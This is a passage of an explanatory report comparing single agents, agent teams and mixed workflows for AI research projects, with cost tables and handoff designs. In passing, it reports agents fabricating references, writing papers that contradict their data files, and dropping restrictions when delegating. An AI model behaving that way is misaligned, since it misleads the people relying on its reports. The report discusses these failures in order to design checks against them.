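In November, Epoch AI repeated the test with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. These tests compare models rather than designs, so they don't show whether a team would have done better. Given these results, neither design should yet run a research project without someone checking the results.

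### The evidence for each phase

For the literature phase, the main evidence for using a team comes from the search systems described earlier, although Kim and colleagues found that teams improved web search by at most 9.2% with equal reasoning budgets. References need checking with either design, because more than a third of Claude Code's papers had fake or incorrect ones. A program can do this by looking up each title and author in a database.

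The evidence on planning is indirect. The relay's discussion produced more varied edits than independent proposals did, which suggests that agents with different roles can help generate ideas. But a protocol also has to satisfy many constraints at once, and in Kim and colleagues' Minecraft planning test, every kind of team did much worse than a single agent. Kimi Code's unfinished projects and Epoch AI's results also suggest that feasibility is the harder part of planning. In the warm-up study, for example, the planner has to consider the models, the hardware and the deadline together to know whether 90 runs will fit the available processor time.

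The comparison by Shen and colleagues is the most directly relevant to experiments, but its task differs from the warm-up study because the agents were supposed to find any change that improved the model. The warm-up study needs the same 90 runs however well the models perform, so an agent that starts improving them has drifted from its goal. Once the plan is fixed, a script can launch the runs, which leaves little for several agents to explore. A single agent could watch for crashes and repair them, and would have the advantage of making the same repair for every configuration.

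On ST-Bench, which covers the analysis phase, workflows with several steps did better, though the baseline had only one turn. Kim and colleagues also found that teams did much better on financial questions, which split into separate searches. A single agent did better in Anthropic's hidden-facts experiment, where the answer depended on combining all the facts. The warm-up study's final analysis is closer to the hidden-facts experiment, because its answer depends on comparing all 18 configurations. Producing a separate plot for each model size is closer to the financial questions.

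The evidence on writing is the weakest. The automatic reviewer rated Claude Code's papers above those of FARS, but it barely distinguishes good papers from bad ones. The more serious problem was that papers contradicted the files they were based on. A reviewer with access to those files can find such contradictions afterwards, whether a single agent or a team wrote the paper. Some claims are easy to check, such as the number of seeds per configuration. But no program can check a whole paper as Lean checked the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so someone still has to judge whether the argument follows from the results.

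None of these studies ran both designs through all five phases on equal budgets. The comparison between FARS and the single agents comes closest, but one FARS paper costs about as much as 115 papers by a single agent. That money could instead buy more seeds, repeated experiments and several independent reviews for one paper. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether a single agent could use a budget that large well, and the Codex reruns suggest that faster hardware alone would not be enough.

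## How can one workflow use both?

A research project can use one agent for phases that require the full context and several for phases that split into independent tasks. In most mixed designs that companies describe, a single agent makes the decisions and does the writing, while subagents read, run isolated jobs or review. The evidence for these designs comes mainly from companies that sell models or tools for building agents.

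### One agent that decides and writes

In Anthropic's research system, subagents search in parallel, but a single agent writes the whole report in one call, as LangChain points out. LangChain argues that conflicts between agents that write do far more damage than conflicts between agents that read. In the warm-up study, the lead agent can see when two subagents return different learning rates for the same paper, and can open the paper to check. But if separate agents write the methods and results from different assumptions, someone has to find the contradiction in the finished text.

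Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* applies the same division to programming. While the main session writes a new feature, side tasks keep coming up, such as finding the shared function that formats dates. A subagent can do these tasks without knowing about the rest of the project.

In Claude Code, a developer can enforce this division by setting each subagent's permissions, for example by letting a reviewer read files but not change them. In the warm-up study, the harness could also block every agent from the test data until the analysis begins.

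Readers still need precise briefs. In an early version of Anthropic's system, the lead agent gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the 2021 car-chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains.

### Calling a subagent like a function

Schmid recommends using subagents like functions in a computer program, which take defined inputs and return a result in a defined format. The main agent makes what looks like an ordinary tool call, specifying a goal, the tools the subagent may use, and an output schema that lists the fields the result must contain. The harness starts a temporary agent, lets it work in its own loop, and returns only the completed fields.

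For a reader in the warm-up study, the fields could be the model size, learning rate, warm-up steps, total training steps, final error and page number. The schema also needs a free-text field, because its designer can't foresee every detail that will matter.

Schmid advises giving a subagent only an instruction when the task has a clear input and output, such as searching documentation. The subagent should receive the full history only if it needs to understand how the work reached its current state, for example to fix a bug after several failed attempts. Copying the history takes more computation because it prevents the server from reusing stored text.

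Manus adopted this approach when it replaced its "management agents" with structured handoffs. Schmid says Manus's largest performance gains over six months came from removing parts of the system, but he gives no measurements.

### Skills instead of specialists

Many specialist agents are the same model with different instructions, so a single agent can often do their work by reading those instructions. A skill is a set of specialist instructions that an agent loads only when it needs them. At the start, the context contains just a short description of each skill. When the agent in the warm-up study reaches the statistics, it loads the statistics skill into the context that already holds the plan and the results, so it doesn't have to hand the work to another agent.

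Suppose a project has twelve skills of 3,000 tokens each. Putting them all in the opening prompt would take up 36,000 tokens at every turn. Putting in only a 50-token description of each would take up 600, and an agent that needs four of the skills would add 12,000 by loading them along the way.

Anthropic recommends putting a shopping agent's instructions in the system prompt if more than a third of traffic needs them, and in a skill otherwise, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic开源电商Agent首曝实测数据*, a Chinese financial news report. By that test, a research project's objective and rules belong in the system prompt.

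In December 2025, Schmid warned against a similar technique, fetching different tool definitions at each step. Changing the definitions breaks the cache, and the model may try to call tools that are no longer in the context. A harness can avoid both problems by adding each skill at the end of the context and leaving it there, although a later compaction may still remove it.

Skills also make it easier to change course. The developers of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, object to rigid roles because real tasks often don't fit a structure designed in advance. In the warm-up study, an analyst might find a suspicious result and need another training run after a role pipeline has finished its training phase. A single agent can load the training instructions again and do the run.

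虎嗅网's *猛蹬了几万行代码之后，我发现多角色Agent 和超长任务可能是两大坑* (2026), an essay on a Chinese technology site, argues that people divide work because nobody can master everything, whereas one model can fill every role. Its example is Sierra, a company that helps businesses build agents. Sierra had separate internal agents for customer service, data analysis, engineering and sales, but merged them into one because employees had to choose between them and tasks that crossed departments lost their context.

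### Anthropic's advice on removing subagents

Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) recommends that many business customers merge their subagents back into the main agent. In the company's comparisons at several customers, a single agent with skills often produced better work than either a team or an agent with one huge prompt, and often cost less and responded faster. Anthropic reports that one customer found a single agent about twice as fast as its team, and that another, with about a dozen specialist agents, struggled to give users a consistent experience.

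Anthropic gives three reasons. An agent that has seen the results of every step can connect them better than one that receives summaries. Skills remove the main reason for spreading instructions over several agents. Models since Claude Opus 4.5 can also do much more than most teams expected. Anthropic cut Claude Code's system prompt by more than 80% for its newer models.

The article also blames the way large companies work. Each department builds its own subagent and improves the score for its own part, while nobody measures the whole system.

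Anthropic still recommends subagents when a full context measurably harms performance, when tasks can run in parallel in contexts the harness can then discard, or when a single agent chooses the wrong tools or has conflicting instructions. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* that Anthropic suggests separating out work such as independent lines of research, components with clear interfaces, and a review that deliberately starts without background knowledge. Anthropic advises against dividing the work by subject.

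The advice includes a way to test each removal. A developer first collects about ten tasks with known good results and has the main agent call the existing subagents as tools, which gives a baseline. The developer then merges one subagent at a time into the main agent, starting with those that wait for one another or use the same data. After each change, the developer should check individual tasks as well as the total score. In one example, a support agent became faster after the merger but began answering questions about delivery dates itself instead of calling the shipping specialist.

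Repeated runs matter too, because in one example a fault appeared in only one of two runs. If a fault occurs half the time, a single run has a 50% chance of missing it, but five runs have only a 3% chance.

These are a vendor's reports about unnamed customers, and Cornelißen notes that the article promotes Anthropic's own migration tools. But Anthropic charges for tokens, so it doesn't obviously benefit from advising customers to use fewer. A bigger limitation for research is that most of the examples involve agents that serve customers, and those agents' tasks are much shorter than a project lasting several days.

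### Sending only the hard requests to a team

In *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) propose choosing a design separately for each request. They used the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash to repeat comparisons that earlier papers had reported for ChatGPT.

| Task | ChatGPT, single agent → team | Gemini 2.0 Flash, single agent → team |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 67.0% → 87.7% | 90.2% → 93.2% |
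| MBPP (programming) | 52.2% → 68.2% | 79.6% → 80.8% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 77% → 85% | 93.8% → 94.6% |

With a stronger model, the team had fewer errors to correct and also corrected a smaller share of them. On HumanEval, the team eliminated 63% of the single agent's errors with ChatGPT and 31% with Gemini. The MBPP comparison is less reliable because Gao and colleagues could not reproduce the original results for the team it used, so they rewrote that team's prompts and removed one of its three agents.

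Teams still helped on problems that were hard for the newer model. On AIME, a set of competition maths problems, a team raised Gemini's score from 25.0% to 38.3% but used about 20 times as many tokens.

One workflow can use both designs by routing requests according to difficulty. A language model scores each request, and the software sends those above a chosen threshold to the team and the rest to the single agent. On a mixture of GSM8K and AIME problems, routing was 2% more accurate than always using the team, at half the cost.

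The other way is a cascade, in which the single agent always tries first and the team takes over only if the answer fails a check. If the single agent passes on a share *p* of requests, the average cost is

*C*_single + (1 − *p*)*C*_team

The cascade uses fewer tokens than always using the team if *p* is greater than *C*_single/*C*_team. On AIME, the single agent used 4,010 tokens per problem and the team used 81,159, so the cascade needed 4,010 + 0.75 × 81,159, or about 64,900 tokens per problem.

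| Task | Single agent | Team | Cascade | Tokens saved compared with the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 93.6% | 94.8% | 88% |
| MBPP | 79.6% | 80.8% | 84.4% | 61% |
| AIME | 25.0% | 38.3% | 38.3% | 20% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (programming) | 22.3% | 23.0% | 32.4% | 3% |

These figures are probably optimistic. The token counts almost exactly match what the formula gives for a check that never makes a mistake. With such a check, the cascade succeeds whenever either design does, so some of its gain comes from having a second attempt. A single agent that tried twice might get much of that gain with fewer tokens. A perfect check is also unrealistic for AIME, because it would require knowing the answer. In research, a cascade suits tasks that software can check, such as repairing a training script.

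### The warm-up study as a mixed workflow

The next table shows the warm-up study divided between one lead agent and several helpers. The figures are invented, as are the earlier turn and token counts they are based on. "Tokens read" counts the whole context again at every turn.

| Agents | Work | Turns in total | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five readers | Read five papers each | 60 | 1.2 million |
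| Lead agent | Briefs, plan, supervision, analysis | 85 | 6.5 million |
| Five experimenters | Train 18 models each | 200 | 5.6 million |
| Writer | Draft and revise the paper | 55 | 3.8 million |
| Reviewer | Compare the paper with the files | 30 | 1.5 million |
| Total | | 430 | 18.6 million |

The five readers work in parallel and return their tables to the lead agent, which writes the protocol and reopens a paper when a table leaves something unclear.

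Each experimenter then trains all 18 configurations once, using its own seed, machine and copy of the code. Dividing the runs by seed is safer than dividing them by warm-up length, because if one experimenter works slightly differently, this affects all six warm-up lengths and is less likely to look like an effect of warm-up. When a run crashes, the experimenter reports it and waits, so the lead agent can choose one fix for everyone.

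The lead agent also does the analysis. Its context grows to about 140,000 tokens by the end of the analysis, which fits in the 200,000-token window, so it still has the reasons behind the plan in context when it interprets the results.

Writing the paper would add another 90,000 tokens and trigger a compaction about two thirds of the way through the draft. The context reset should therefore come between the analysis and the paper. The agent saves its findings to files, and the harness restarts it as the writer. Anthropic's research agents similarly summarise a completed phase and save the essential information before starting the next.

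The reviewer starts with the paper, the protocol and read-only access to the code and logs, but not the lead agent's reasoning. It reports each problem along with the file that proves it. The writer has to correct anything the files contradict but may reject complaints about style, and revises the paper only once.

### What each handoff contains

Every handoff should contain the original question and the three rules word for word. The harness should copy them from a file that no agent can edit, because lead agents sometimes drop restrictions when they delegate. If the question and rules take up about 100 tokens, giving them to twelve helpers, including the writer, adds only about 1,200 tokens in total to their opening prompts.

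Workloft's *Ship's Log* (2026) describes a small company's test of running without a fixed copy of the rules. The first compaction lost the exact wording of all 22 rules. A rule can keep its meaning when reworded, but when the model could not guess what a rule had said, it gave confident wrong answers. Pinning the rules in the context preserved all 22.

| Handoff | Contents besides the question and rules |
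|---|---|
| Lead agent to reader | Five papers, the output fields, what the other readers cover |
| Reader to lead agent | Completed fields with page numbers, anything unexpected |
| Lead agent to experimenter | Final protocol, training script, seed, when to stop and report |
| Experimenter to lead agent | Results for 18 runs, location of the logs, every departure from the protocol |
| Lead agent to writer | Protocol, results, statistics, plots, explanations already ruled out, known weaknesses |
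| Writer to reviewer | Paper, protocol, location of the code and logs |
| Reviewer to writer | Each problem, with the file and line that prove it |

### Comparing the cost of three versions

The single-agent estimate below uses the original 350 turns and three compactions. For a version that gives every phase to a team, it's reasonable to multiply the turns by 3.8, the ratio of orchestrator-team turns to single-agent turns in Kim and colleagues' results. This team estimate assumes the team's contexts are as long on average as those in the mixed workflow. The estimates use the earlier prices of $3 per million new tokens and $0.30 per million stored tokens, and exclude the cost of output and of training the models.

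| Version | Turns | Tokens read | Cost of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent throughout | 350 | 35 million | $12 |
| Mixed workflow | 430 | 19 million | $8 |
| Team throughout | 1,350 | 58 million | $24 |

The team's figure could be much too low. Anthropic's general estimate is that teams use 3 to 10 times as many tokens, which would put the figure between about 106 and 353 million.

The agents in the mixed workflow read less in total than the single agent, mainly because the experimenters have short contexts. A single agent could reduce its reading by about as much by resetting its context after every five papers and every 18 training runs. Working in parallel mostly saves time. The longest chain in the mixed workflow is about 220 turns, compared with 350 for the single agent, even though only the mixed workflow includes a review.

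Crashes could also erase the saving. If they doubled the number of turns each experimenter needed, the experimenters alone would read about 21 million tokens, and the whole workflow would read about as much as the single agent.

A user can test each part by removing it, as Anthropic advises. The reviewer and the revision together use about 2.6 million tokens, or 14% of the total. To find out whether they are worth that many tokens, the user could plant known faults, such as a missing seed or a number that doesn't match the logs, in ten small finished studies and count how many the reviewer finds that the writer would have missed.
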